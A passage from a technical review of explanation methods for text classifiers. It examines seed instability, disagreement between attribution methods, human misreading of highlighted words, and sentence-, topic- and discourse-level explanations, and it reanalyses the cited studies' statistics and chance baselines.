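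One possible remedy is to retrain less of the network. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert froze the main body of CamemBERT and trained only the classification layers on top. Average accuracy remained at 96.0% and the noise fell significantly. Storing the weights with fewer bits, which also simplifies the model, did not reduce the noise. When each explanation of a 51-word text was limited to its top seven words, 100 frozen models chose only ten different words between them, while the fully trained models chose most of the words in the text. But Bogaert and Standaert warn that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it. The frozen part also came from a training run with random elements, and repeating that run with other seeds would take far more computation.

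Another reply is that people also disagree about which words matter. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, conclude that model explanations are not systematically more variable than human ones. This makes the variation less of a problem, but one model's highlights still describe only that model.

The problem extends beyond LRP and text. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared attributions from speech classifiers trained with different seeds and mostly found agreement below 0.6. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, reaching about 0.7 for identifying a speaker's gender. In most cases, LIME barely did better than randomly shuffled scores.

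In the journalism study, Bogaert and colleagues suggest that single-word scores may be too simple for the features a transformer uses, and that this mismatch could make the explanations less stable. They did not test the idea. Scoring larger units such as clauses would help if equivalent models rely on the same clause but weight different words within it, because their clause scores would agree where their word scores do not. If the models rely on different clauses, the disagreement will remain, and an explanation that hid it would be less faithful.

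### Methods that disagree about the same model

Retraining changes the classifier, so some change in the explanation is expected. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that disagreement between two methods applied to the same fixed classifier is a separate problem. Such disagreement is also common. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlations between the methods' rankings were below 0.5.

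Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, looked for a linguistic pattern in how explanation methods disagree. Their classifier, a small transformer named DistilBERT, reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They explained its decisions on 9,842 sentence pairs with six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and variants of the two gradient methods that multiply the result by the input. They kept the four highest-scoring tokens from each explanation, because people marked about four on average.

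The methods highlighted different kinds of words. About a tenth of the top tokens from Integrated Gradients and the two multiplied variants were punctuation marks. As in the experiments with names, this is suspicious, because nearly every example ends both its sentences with a full stop. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find roughly where an important passage is without identifying the right word. The kinds of words that LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient ranked highly were closer to those chosen by human annotators.

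The contrast was sharpest in two-word phrases of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". In a set of phrases that several of the methods selected, the plain gradient picked the noun 1,951 times, and in 899 of those cases the gradient multiplied by the input picked the determiner. A reader would see "ships" highlighted in one explanation and "the" in the other, although both methods found the same phrase.

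This suggests that the methods might agree better on phrases. Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each example into short syntactic spans and counted a span as selected if it contained at least one selected token. They also let the number of selected tokens vary with the text, selecting only tokens whose scores were above average and higher than those of their immediate neighbours. To measure agreement between two methods, they gave 1 to each unit that both selected and 0.5 to each unit that only one selected, then averaged over those units. The measure runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. Agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans.

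Some increase was inevitable, since two methods are more likely to hit the same span by chance than the same token. The researchers first estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which leaves a larger advantage for spans. However, that estimate assumes exactly four selected tokens, while the variable rule often selects more. They later shuffled each method's own scores and applied the variable rule, which is a fairer baseline:

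| | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance agreement with four selected tokens | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Chance agreement with the variable rule, averaged over the six methods | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Against the fairer baseline, agreement between the methods was about 0.03 above chance for both tokens and spans. This does not establish that spans resolve the disagreement, although they can in particular cases, such as "the ships". Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input often agreed no better with the other methods than with shuffled scores. When Kamp and colleagues ignored negative scores in setting the threshold, all six methods beat their baselines.

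The spans are also very short. An average example has 24.4 tokens in 15.3 spans, or 1.6 tokens per span. The study therefore provides little evidence about clauses or sentences, which are many times longer.

Sarpong and Commey offer the best defence of attribution methods here. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may compute different quantities, as the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP do. On this view, disagreement is informative only when the methods share the same settings, such as the baseline and the way of altering the text. Before drawing any conclusion, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units.

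That answer is good for researchers but poor for ordinary users, who see highlighted text without being told what the colours measure. Highlighting larger units would not solve this problem, because LIME and Kernel SHAP weight altered texts differently whether the altered parts are words or paragraphs, and a gradient still differs from the effect of a deletion. The sensible remedy is to choose a method that suits the question and state that choice alongside the explanation.

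### Readers who misjudge the colours

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can mislead if people misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by showing 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded red at a random strength. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. If people read importance from the colour alone, other properties of the word should not affect their ratings.

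The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings to estimate the effect of each factor while controlling for the others and for differences between participants. Colour mattered by far the most, as it should, with a test statistic ($F$) of 729. Word length had a much smaller $F$ of 4.2, but its effect was still highly significant. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words fill a larger coloured area, and then declined. Ratings also depended on the length of the sentence, how emotionally charged the word was, how its shade ranked among the others in the sentence, and how many sentences the participant had already seen.

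Some participants' comments show that they substituted their own judgement for the explanation. One saw a full stop shaded red, could not see why it would matter, and rated it 3. Highlighting is supposed to reveal when a classifier relies on something unexpected, so a reader who discounts unexpected highlights will miss the most useful information.

Two further experiments confirmed the word-length effect. In one, 25 German speakers rated sentences for a fact-checking task, and the effect levelled off at around 15 letters. In the other, 60 people rated English review sentences coloured with real Integrated Gradients scores. This experiment also compared ordinary colouring with two alternatives.

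One alternative was a bar chart with a bar of the same width for every word, so that long words did not get more ink than short ones. The other corrected the colours in advance. The researchers used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker in small steps until the predicted error shrank.

| Display | Effect of word length | Effect of how many sentences a person has seen | Overall ratings |
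|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colouring | Present | Present | Reference level |
| Bar chart | Removed | Present | 0.60 lower |
| Corrected colours | Replaced by a different distortion | Removed | 1.11 higher |

The last column uses the statistical model's internal scale, which does not correspond exactly to points on the 1–7 scale. Each alternative fixed one problem, but neither corrected most of the remaining biases. For example, bars did not stop people from judging a word relative to the others in its sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected that they would, because bars have a visible top and bottom.

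The effect of word length is a fault of the display. Other errors may depend on using single words as the unit, because people read phrases as wholes. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shading of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences, told participants that the model was separating facts from non-facts, and again asked for importance ratings from 1 to 7. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and often occurred together, as in "ice hockey".

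With random shades, the results were as follows:

| Factor | $F$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of the rated word | 580.89 | below 0.0001 |
| Length of the rated word | 16.44 | below 0.0001 |
| Shade of the word to the left, not in the same phrase | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| Shade of the word to the left, in the same phrase | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Shade of the word to the right, not in the same phrase | 0.47 | 0.049 |
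| Shade of the word to the right, in the same phrase | 0.00 | 0.578 |

Within a phrase such as "New York", a strongly shaded word on the left made a moderately shaded word next to it seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so in "New York since its IPO", a dark "York" would make "since" seem less important than its own shade warranted. Jacovi and colleagues call these effects assimilation and contrast, terms from psychology for judgements that move towards or away from something a person has just seen.

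The effects of neighbours are real but probably small. Two of the three significant results only just pass the usual threshold of 0.05, and an $F$ of 0.5 is tiny compared with the 581 for the word's own shade. With SHAP scores, the influence came instead from the word on the right within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof of existence for English-speaking crowdworkers reading coloured text. The word-length result has better support, since it appeared in all three earlier experiments and in both of theirs.

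They still question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Giving "New York" one score and one colour would stop its two words from distorting each other, but neighbouring phrases would still contrast, and readers could still dismiss highlights that surprise them. If longer words look more important because more area is coloured, shading whole sentences could make that problem worse.

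## Explaining with sentences, phrases and topics

Sentences are the easiest units larger than words to try. Standard software can find them, and they keep each word with the words that qualify it. If word-level explanations fail mainly because their units are too small, sentences, phrases or topics could solve the problem without any theory of discourse.

Zafar and colleagues argue for sentence-level explanations and test them. They argue that single words lose the context that a model such as BERT uses, that highlighted words are often numerous and repetitive, and that readers have to piece scattered words together. A text also has far fewer sentences than tokens, so SHAP needs less computation and gives more consistent results when it scores sentences. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) adds that word-level LIME, word-level SHAP and deletion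 tests all rely on unnatural texts. It reports better fidelity for GUTEK, a simple sentence-based method.

### Two ways to score a sentence

A sentence can be scored by adding up its tokens' scores, which Zafar and colleagues call indirect scoring, or by treating it as a single feature, which they call direct scoring. Indirect scoring suits methods whose attributions add up to the classifier's score, such as SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP, but not the plain gradient. Direct scoring works with any method that alters the text, but not with Integrated Gradients.

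Some researchers average the token scores instead of adding them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does so when tracing how earlier sentences influence the ones a language model generates. This choice can reverse the ranking of two sentences. For example, a twenty-token sentence with one score of 1 and nineteen scores of 0 has a sum of 1 and an average of 0.05. A two-token sentence with scores of 0.2 and 0.2 has a smaller sum, 0.4, but a larger average, 0.2.

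### Agreement between models and between runs

Zafar and colleagues compared sentences with tokens as units of explanation on three datasets, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They took the top quarter of the units from each of two explanations of the same text and measured the overlap between the two sets as intersection over union, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing.

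One test compared two models trained from different random starting values, whose explanations should overlap heavily. Another compared a trained model with an "untrained" one, which kept the trained encoder that turns text into numbers but had random weights in the layers that turn those numbers into a label. Here the overlap should be low, because an explanation that stays the same does not depend on what those layers learned. The researchers also ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text to measure how much its sampling changed the result.

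The table gives the median difference between sentence overlap and token overlap, in percentage points, as a range across the four models. A positive number means that sentences overlapped more than tokens. All results use SHAP.

| | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative | Which of five conditions | Promotional or neutral tone |
| Average length | 232 words, 10 sentences | 184 words, 8 sentences | 2,603 words, 117 sentences |
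| Two trained models, direct scoring | +5 to +22 | +9 to +17 | −25 to −4 |
| Trained and untrained model, direct scoring | −17 to +14 | −17 to +2 | −44 to −6 |
| Repeated runs, direct scoring | +62 to +67 | +25 to +65 | +12 to +36 |
| Repeated runs, indirect scoring | −5 to 0 | −2 to +13 | −17 to +8 |

The clearest result comes from the repeated runs, where direct scoring made SHAP much more consistent but indirect scoring mostly did not. The gain therefore comes from having fewer units to score. SHAP was allowed to score 2,048 subsets, plus two more for each unit. That budget could cover all 1,024 subsets of a ten-sentence review, but only a tiny fraction of the $2^{232}$ subsets of 232 words. Indirect scoring adds up the token scores afterwards, which leaves most of their sampling noise in place.

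### What chance alone produces

For BERT on film reviews, the two trained models had the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, but never the same set of top tokens. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of reviews, and no top tokens in common in 8%. Zafar and colleagues read both contrasts as evidence that sentence explanations are more robust than token explanations.

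These figures need a baseline. Suppose two rankings of eight sentences have nothing to do with each other and each selects its top two. Eight sentences form 28 possible pairs, so whichever pair one ranking selects, the other has these chances of matching it:

| Sentences in common | Number of pairs | Probability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 54% | 0 |
| One | 12 | 43% | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 4% | 1 |

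Two unrelated rankings therefore have no selected sentences in common slightly more often than the trained and untrained models did. How often this happens depends on length and rounding. For ten sentences, it is 62% of the time if each ranking selects two and 29% if each selects three. Still, chance would produce a roughly similar bar at zero in the sentence histogram, so the bar's height is weak evidence about the quality of the explanations.

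Unlike unrelated rankings of sentences, unrelated rankings of tokens are almost certain to overlap because a text has so many tokens. In a 232-word review, each ranking selects 58 words, and two unrelated selections share 14 or 15 of them on average, an overlap of about 14%. If the rankings were unrelated for both sentences and tokens, the median overlap would be 0 for sentences of the eight-sentence text and about 14% for tokens, so sentences would appear better by 14 points. The differences for film reviews were −17, −16 and −11 with three of the models, and +14 with RoBERTa. Most or all of the apparent advantage in this test could come from counting larger units.

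The share of reviews with no tokens in common, 8%, is higher than chance would produce, and differences in the models' predicted labels may explain it. The untrained BERT model labelled only 27% of the film reviews correctly, far worse than tossing a coin, so it usually predicted the opposite of the trained model. Words that support "positive" in one model would then be compared with words that support "negative" in the other.

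The agreement between the two trained models is more convincing, since the same two sentences were selected 53% of the time, compared with 4% expected by chance. But the comparison with tokens is unfair, because two selections of tokens are identical only if all 58 match. A fair comparison would measure each unit against its own chance level. When Kamp and colleagues did this for short phrases, the phrases' advantage over tokens disappeared.

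On Wikipedia articles, sentence rankings overlapped less than token rankings both between two trained models, where low overlap is a weakness, and between a trained and an untrained model, where it is a strength. The simplest explanation is that the sentence rankings were noisier, which lowers overlap in both tests. In most other cases, Integrated Gradients showed the reverse, with sentence rankings overlapping more than token rankings in both tests.

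### Losing precision

In an appendix, Zafar and colleagues removed tokens or sentences in order of importance until the classifier changed its label. With BERT and SHAP, they had to remove 15% of a film review when deleting tokens and 61% when deleting directly scored sentences. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 38% and 57%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that important words are spread throughout a text, so almost every sentence must be removed before the label changes.

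The test favours small units, because deleting a sentence also deletes all its neutral words. It is more useful for comparing the two ways of scoring sentences. The researchers had to remove 68% of a film review with indirect scoring and 61% with direct scoring, and direct scoring did better for all four models on all three datasets. Scoring sentences as wholes, where the method allows it, is therefore the better way to find out which ones matter.

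### Labelling texts with highlighted sentences

Zafar and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to label film reviews and extracts from Wikipedia articles. Some saw plain text, some saw highlighted words and some saw highlighted sentences. The highlights came from applying SHAP to a BERT classifier. They covered at most 10% of each text, and the researchers cut off any sentence that went over the limit. In an average film review, 10% is 23 words, about the length of one sentence, which means many participants in the sentence group must have seen fragments.

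Besides accuracy and time, the study reports the information transfer rate, which is the mutual information between people's answers and the true labels, divided by the average time per text. The rate is zero for pure guessing and high when people are both accurate and fast.

| Texts | Highlighting | Accuracy | Minutes for 50 texts | Information transfer rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
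| Film reviews | None | 0.87 | 35.2 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews | Words | 0.80 | 34.7 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | Sentences | 0.84 | 35.1 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia | None | 0.62 | 38.2 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia | Words | 0.61 | 52.2 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences | 0.65 | 34.1 | 0.0018 |

Highlighting sentences worked better than highlighting words on both datasets, but on film reviews people were most accurate with no highlighting. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help only with hard tasks, which evidently included judging the tone of a Wikipedia article.

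The statistical support is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The paper calls the improvement on Wikipedia significant, but its tests give $p = 0.19$ for accuracy across the three groups and $p = 0.10$ for words against sentences. On film reviews, the three groups did differ ($p = 0.001$), mainly because highlighted words lowered accuracy. Comparing words with sentences gave $p = 0.03$, above the corrected threshold of 0.017. The tests also treat every answer as independent, but each person labelled 50 texts, so the 2,150 answers about film reviews came from only about 43 people and the 1,950 about Wikipedia from about 39. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the $p$-values suggest.

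Participants tried to guess the true label, not the classifier's output. Zafar and colleagues chose this task because the classifier was nearly always right, which makes the two almost the same, and because people often use explanations to help them label texts. But the two tasks differ when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a positive review negative because of one sarcastic sentence, a faithful explanation highlights that sentence. This would help someone predict the classifier's output but might mislead someone looking for the true label. Participants could also read the surrounding text and form their own judgment. The study therefore measures whether highlights help people label texts, and gives little evidence about whether sentences help them understand a classifier.

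### Topics built into the classifier

Highlighted sentences don't show the reader how a mixture of praise and criticism led to one label. In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, Gui and He (2022) propose grouping the sentences by topic and giving each topic its own sentiment. Their system, HINT, is a classifier that produces explanations as it works. It cannot explain an existing classifier, so anyone who wants its explanations has to use HINT instead.

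HINT computes two lists of numbers for each sentence $i$. One, $s_i$, gives more weight to words that help predict the label, such as "worst". The other, $z_i$, gives the probability that the sentence belongs to each of 50 topics (30 for news), which HINT learns without using the labels. Training pushes the two to capture different information. HINT then links every pair of sentences according to how similar their topics are, and uses the links to mix the sentences' representations:

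$$e_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i\cdot z_k)},\qquad s_i'=\operatorname{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_j e_{ij}\,W s_j\Bigr)$$

The weight $e_{ij}$ is large when sentences $i$ and $j$ share a topic. $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. HINT averages the mixed representations $s_i'$ and predicts the label from the average.

To explain the prediction, HINT reports the most probable topic of each sentence and feeds the sentence's own representation to the final layer to obtain a label for it. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a hostile review of six sentences:

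| Topic | Sentences | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Awful movie | 1 and 6: poor editing; the film is a mess | Strongly negative |
| Actor performance | 2: actors forget their lines | Negative |
| Injury | 3: the heroine is shot in the chest but limps | Neutral |
| Inconsistent plot | 4 and 5: no real plot; a silly scene with a hang-glider | Negative |

The researchers wrote these topic names by hand. HINT itself produces a cloud of typical words for each topic, but a program can also extract a key phrase from the text to use as the name.

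HINT's accuracy was 89.1% on film reviews, 98.4% on patients' reviews of health services and 95.4% on *Guardian* articles. It beat all the classifiers the researchers compared it with, including BERT, which scored 87.6%, 97.5% and 94.3%. But their BERT was rather weak on film reviews. Zafar and colleagues' version reached 92%, although on a different split of the data.

To test the explanations, Yan and colleagues removed the words that HINT ranked highest, and did the same for VMASK, a classifier that learns to hide unimportant words. With 20 words removed, accuracy on film reviews fell by 1.2% for HINT and 1.1% for VMASK. With 60 removed, it fell by 4.6% and 2.3%. HINT's list included topic words such as "comedies" and "screenwriter", which seem to carry no opinion but evidently affected its predictions. However, each method explains its own classifier, so VMASK's accuracy may have fallen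 less because its classifier is less sensitive to missing words.

Removing words does not test whether the grouping into topics matters to the classifier. The researchers also trained versions of HINT without the links between sentences, which gives a better indication. Accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points on both sets of reviews and by 0.5 on the *Guardian* articles. The full version may still use the links, since retraining lets a network compensate for a missing part. But the results on the reviews give little reason to think that HINT needed to group sentences by topic to classify them, even if readers find the groups helpful.

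Three evaluators with degrees in computer science rated explanations of 100 texts on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | What it shows | Correctness | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | Important words and sentences | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.79 |
| VMASK | Important words | 4.13 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| HINT | Words, sentence labels and topics | 4.37 | 4.28 | 4.11 |

"Correctness" here means how well the evaluators could infer the label from the explanation. HINT came first on every measure, but larger units did not guarantee a better rating, since VMASK, which highlights only words, beat HAN, which also marks sentences. The evaluators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their faithfulness ratings are also open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot see whether an explanation matches how a classifier works.

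Another test used beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about particular qualities. For appearance, 84.4% of the text that HINT selected was in the marked sentences, compared with 76.1% for HAN and 33.8% for VMASK. Most of the gap between VMASK and the other two probably arose because VMASK selected the top 15% of words, while HINT and HAN each selected one whole sentence.

HINT's links show that two sentences share a topic, but not whether one supports, contradicts or overrides the other. HINT also loses contrasts within a sentence, because it gives each sentence one main topic and one label. It would have to treat "Although the acting is superb, the plot is dull" as being about either acting or plot.

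### From sentences down to phrases

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) present MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. The method starts with sentences and divides only the most important ones, so a reader can see which part of an important sentence mattered without seeing a score for every word in the text. They made it to explain generated text, such as summaries and answers to questions about a passage, not for classification.

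Attribution methods need a number to explain, so MExGen first has to turn the generated text into one. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the altered input and $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original output. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original. Treating a classifier's output as a single token makes $S(x)$ the log probability of the predicted label. MExGen could therefore explain classifiers in principle, but the paper does not test this.

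MExGen scores each sentence by removing it, alone or with a few others, and measuring the change in $S$. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases of up to ten words, or into single words for short passages, and scores the new list of sentences and smaller pieces. Suppose an article has 20 sentences of five phrases each. Removing each phrase in turn takes 100 runs of the model. Removing each sentence in turn takes 20, and splitting the top three leaves 17 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 32 runs. The total is 52 runs, and the reader sees 32 scores instead of 100.

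MExGen saves work by splitting only the sentences with the highest scores, which would be a drawback for classification. A sentence whose praise and criticism cancel out gets a score near zero, so MExGen would leave it whole and the explanation would show neither. MExGen would also tend to leave whole any sentence that counts strongly against the label.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by removing the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. They compared it with PartitionSHAP, which divides a text into spans and gives all the tokens in a span the same score. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On a small summarisation model, a version of MExGen based on LIME scored 13.6 and PartitionSHAP scored 9.4, where higher is better. The exception was Flan-UL2 on one set of news articles, where MExGen scored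 32.1 and PartitionSHAP scored 33.2.

These results are better evidence about how to choose which texts to test than about the best size of unit, since PartitionSHAP also scores spans. Ordinary LIME did worse than the researchers' version even when it used the same sentences and phrases. Their version removes no more than two or three units at a time, so it stays closer to the original text. Simply removing one unit at a time came close to the best results.

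MExGen also beat the models' own explanations. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank the parts of an article by their importance to its summary, its rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5 on two datasets, against 12.7 and 14.1 for MExGen. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) likewise found that its method chose influential sentences better than models did when explaining themselves. It also notes that removal tests are limited for generated text because a model can produce a plausible output from memory without the sentences it originally relied on.

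Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about which explanations seemed to describe the model better. Participants rated the LIME-based version of MExGen above the SHAP-based one, although the two had performed almost equally in automated tests. Their ratings of the LIME-based version and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although PartitionSHAP had performed much worse in those tests on the same model and dataset.

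The survey also compared highlighted sentences with the mixture of sentences and phrases. The mixture was slightly more popular (56.2% to 43.8%), but the difference was not significant. Participants did not see a version that highlighted only single words, so the survey does not show whether they preferred larger units to words.

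## Explaining with discourse units and relations

Two writers can use the same facts to reach opposite conclusions by changing which fact they lead with, which they concede and which they use as evidence. Sentence and topic scores do not record these roles. Supporters of discourse-level explanations argue that an explanation has to show how a text is organised, because the text persuades or informs through its organisation.

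Devatine, Muller and Braud (2023), in *An Integrated Approach for Political Bias Prediction and Explanation*, apply this argument to political news. They argue that research on biased reporting has concentrated on local wording and neglected how articles present information. Their example is a short passage that denies the January weather is abnormal, attributes it to natural climate patterns, and accuses the mainstream media of promoting climate change "to push their own agenda". Highlighting "climate" and "media" would show the passage's topic, but not that the writer offers natural patterns as the reason for the denial and the agenda as the motive for the coverage.

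*Stance Detection with Explanations* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2024) makes a similar case about stance detection, the task of deciding whether an article supports or opposes a claim. It compares its method with an earlier one that highlights words. In an article supporting the claim that home birth is a safe choice, the earlier method marked phrases such as "choice", "best managed" and "safe option", which could all appear in an article opposing home birth too.

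Because a classifier may ignore a text's organisation, Devatine et al. and Saha et al. both build a discourse tree into the classifier so that it influences the decision. Devatine et al.'s classifier learns the tree, while Saha et al. get theirs from an RST parser.

### A classifier that learns its own tree

Devatine's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Discourse-Driven Prediction and Characterization of Textual Bias*, which extends this work, gives several reasons for not using a parser. A parser's mistakes carry over into every later step. Training one requires texts annotated by experts, which is expensive. Parsers also do worse on kinds of text missing from their training data, which may be why Ji and Smith's parser-based classifier did poorly on legislative bills.

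The classifier therefore needs only the first stage of parsing, the division into EDUs. A network that reads words in sequence turns each EDU into a list of numbers, or vector. The classifier then gives every EDU a weight for being the root of the tree, and every ordered pair of EDUs a weight for being linked as parent and child. The weight of a whole tree, $w(T)$, is the product of the weights of its root and its links. The probability that EDU $i$ is the parent of EDU $j$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to trees containing that link:

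$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{T\ni(i\to j)}w(T)}{\sum_{T}w(T)}$$

Two EDUs can form only two trees, one with EDU 1 at the root and one with EDU 2. Suppose EDU 1 has a weight of 3 as the root, EDU 2 has a weight of 1, and a link in either direction has a weight of 2. The trees weigh 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the link from EDU 1 to EDU 2 has a probability of 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. An average article in the main dataset has 58 EDUs, which can form more than $10^{100}$ trees. The matrix-tree theorem from graph theory gives the sums of tree weights from a matrix, without listing the trees.

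The classifier uses the probabilities to update each EDU's vector with the vectors of its probable parents and children. Repeating this step adds information from EDUs farther away in the tree. The classifier then sums the vectors, weighting each by its EDU's probability of being the root, and predicts the label from the sum.

Training adjusts the weights only to improve the prediction of the political label. The classifier never sees an example discourse tree, so the structure it learns need not resemble one. For the explanation, the researchers use an algorithm to extract the best-scoring tree from the link probabilities. This tree simplifies what the classifier does, because the prediction uses all the probable links at once.

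Articles mostly carry the political label of the outlet that published them, so a classifier could do well by recognising the outlet. To discourage this, the researchers added a component that predicts the outlet, and trained the rest of the network to make those predictions fail. For two of their three datasets, Allsides and C-POLITICS, they also tested the classifier on outlets absent from the training data. Both have the labels left, centre and right. The third dataset, Hyperpartisan, separates articles that take an extreme political position from those that do not.

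The table gives the percentage of test articles that each classifier labelled correctly. The top row can be calculated from the number of test articles with each label.

| Classifier | Allsides | C-POLITICS | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 46.1 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa | 52.6 | 49.2 | 80.4 |
| Longformer, a transformer for long texts | 56.1 | 55.1 | 85.2 |
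| POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on political news | 60.4 | 60.5 | 85.8 |
| Learned tree over sentences | 48.8 | 48.6 | 75.6 |
| Learned tree over EDUs | 54.4 | 53.6 | 78.7 |

Replacing sentences with EDUs raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average, although each figure comes from a single training run. The EDU version also beat RoBERTa on Allsides and C-POLITICS, which have the longer articles. But on Allsides it was only about eight points better than always answering "left", and it trailed POLITICS by six or seven points on every dataset, so anyone who wants an explanation based on the learned tree has to accept a less accurate classifier.

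### Deleting words, clauses and links

To explain the classifier's decisions, Devatine and colleagues adapted LIME, which deletes random words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. LIME works poorly on long texts. An Allsides article has 1,257 tokens on average, and even 10,000 altered copies cover a negligible share of the possible combinations of deletions. The researchers used several methods to reduce the number of pieces of text LIME can delete.

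Some variants delete only certain kinds of words. One leaves out very common words such as "the". Another deletes only named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). A third deletes only discourse connectives, using a list of 173 words and phrases that the thesis describes as shallow signs of how an argument is built. Other variants delete whole sentences or EDUs.

The two-level variant runs LIME on EDUs, keeps the ten most influential, and runs LIME again on the words inside them to produce a list of influential words. Finally, the structural variant deletes links from the extracted tree, so its explanation is a list of influential pairs of EDUs. This variant works only with a classifier that uses a tree, whereas the others can explain any text classifier.

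The researchers evaluated the explanations of 100 Allsides articles in three ways. One was the deletion test, which works like comprehensiveness but masks the highest-scoring 10% of units, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measures the classifier's performance at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is small if performance drops sharply early on.

Another measure tests whether the explanation reflects the classifier's confidence. When the classifier is confident, the attributions for the chosen label should be much higher than those for the other labels. The measure is the average error in predicting the classifier's confidence from that gap. The last measure, consistency, is the correlation between how similarly the classifier processes two articles and how similar their explanations are.

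| What LIME deletes | Deletion test (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: random scores | 47.45 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Any word (plain LIME) | 45.78 | 0.036 | −0.003 |
| Words other than very common ones | 44.80 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Discourse connectives | 43.14 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| EDUs | 38.80 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Sentences | 37.90 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
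| Words within the top EDUs | 36.40 | 0.034 | 0.131 |
| Links in the tree | 36.00 | 0.038 | 0.065 |
| Named entities | 35.25 | 0.033 | 0.176 |

Plain LIME, the word-level method, is a weak baseline on articles this long. Its deletion score differed from that of random scores by only 1.67 points, less than its standard deviation of 2.2 when the researchers repeated it ten times. Most of the variants did better with 1,000 altered copies than plain LIME did with 10,000, so they at least explain a long text with much less computation.

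The advantage of larger units does not depend on discourse theory. Sentences scored slightly better than EDUs on the deletion test, although the difference of 0.9 is too small to mean much. EDUs did better on the other two measures, which partly supports the researchers' preference for them.

Named entities beat every discourse variant on the deletion test and on consistency. The names that LIME ranked highest included Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton for the left, Donald Trump and Paul Manafort for the centre, and Steve Scalise and Michael Cohen for the right. Names reveal little about how an article is organised, but they were the best guide to what this classifier used. Connectives, which signal organisation, came close to plain LIME.

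The figures do not justify a finer ranking, because named entities, links and words within the top EDUs are all within 1.2 points of one another and the researchers measured the spread only for plain LIME. The variants also delete very different amounts of text at each step, so a low score may partly reflect the size of the unit. Connectives are few and short, which limits how far removing them can lower performance, and many discourse relations have no connective.

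### Reading the explanations

The researchers looked for patterns by reading the explanations. On Allsides, the most influential connectives for left-wing articles included "absolutely", "surely" and "maybe", which the researchers associate with certainty and uncertainty. Those for the centre, such as "then" and "frequently", concerned time and frequency. Those for the right included "though", "however", "obviously" and "naturally", which the researchers associate with contrast and emphasis.

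These patterns did not hold in C-POLITICS, where "however" and "obviously" were among the top connectives for the centre and neither appeared in the list for the right. The two datasets cover different outlets and years, so each list may accurately describe what its classifier learned, but the lists are poor evidence that the political right argues by contrast.

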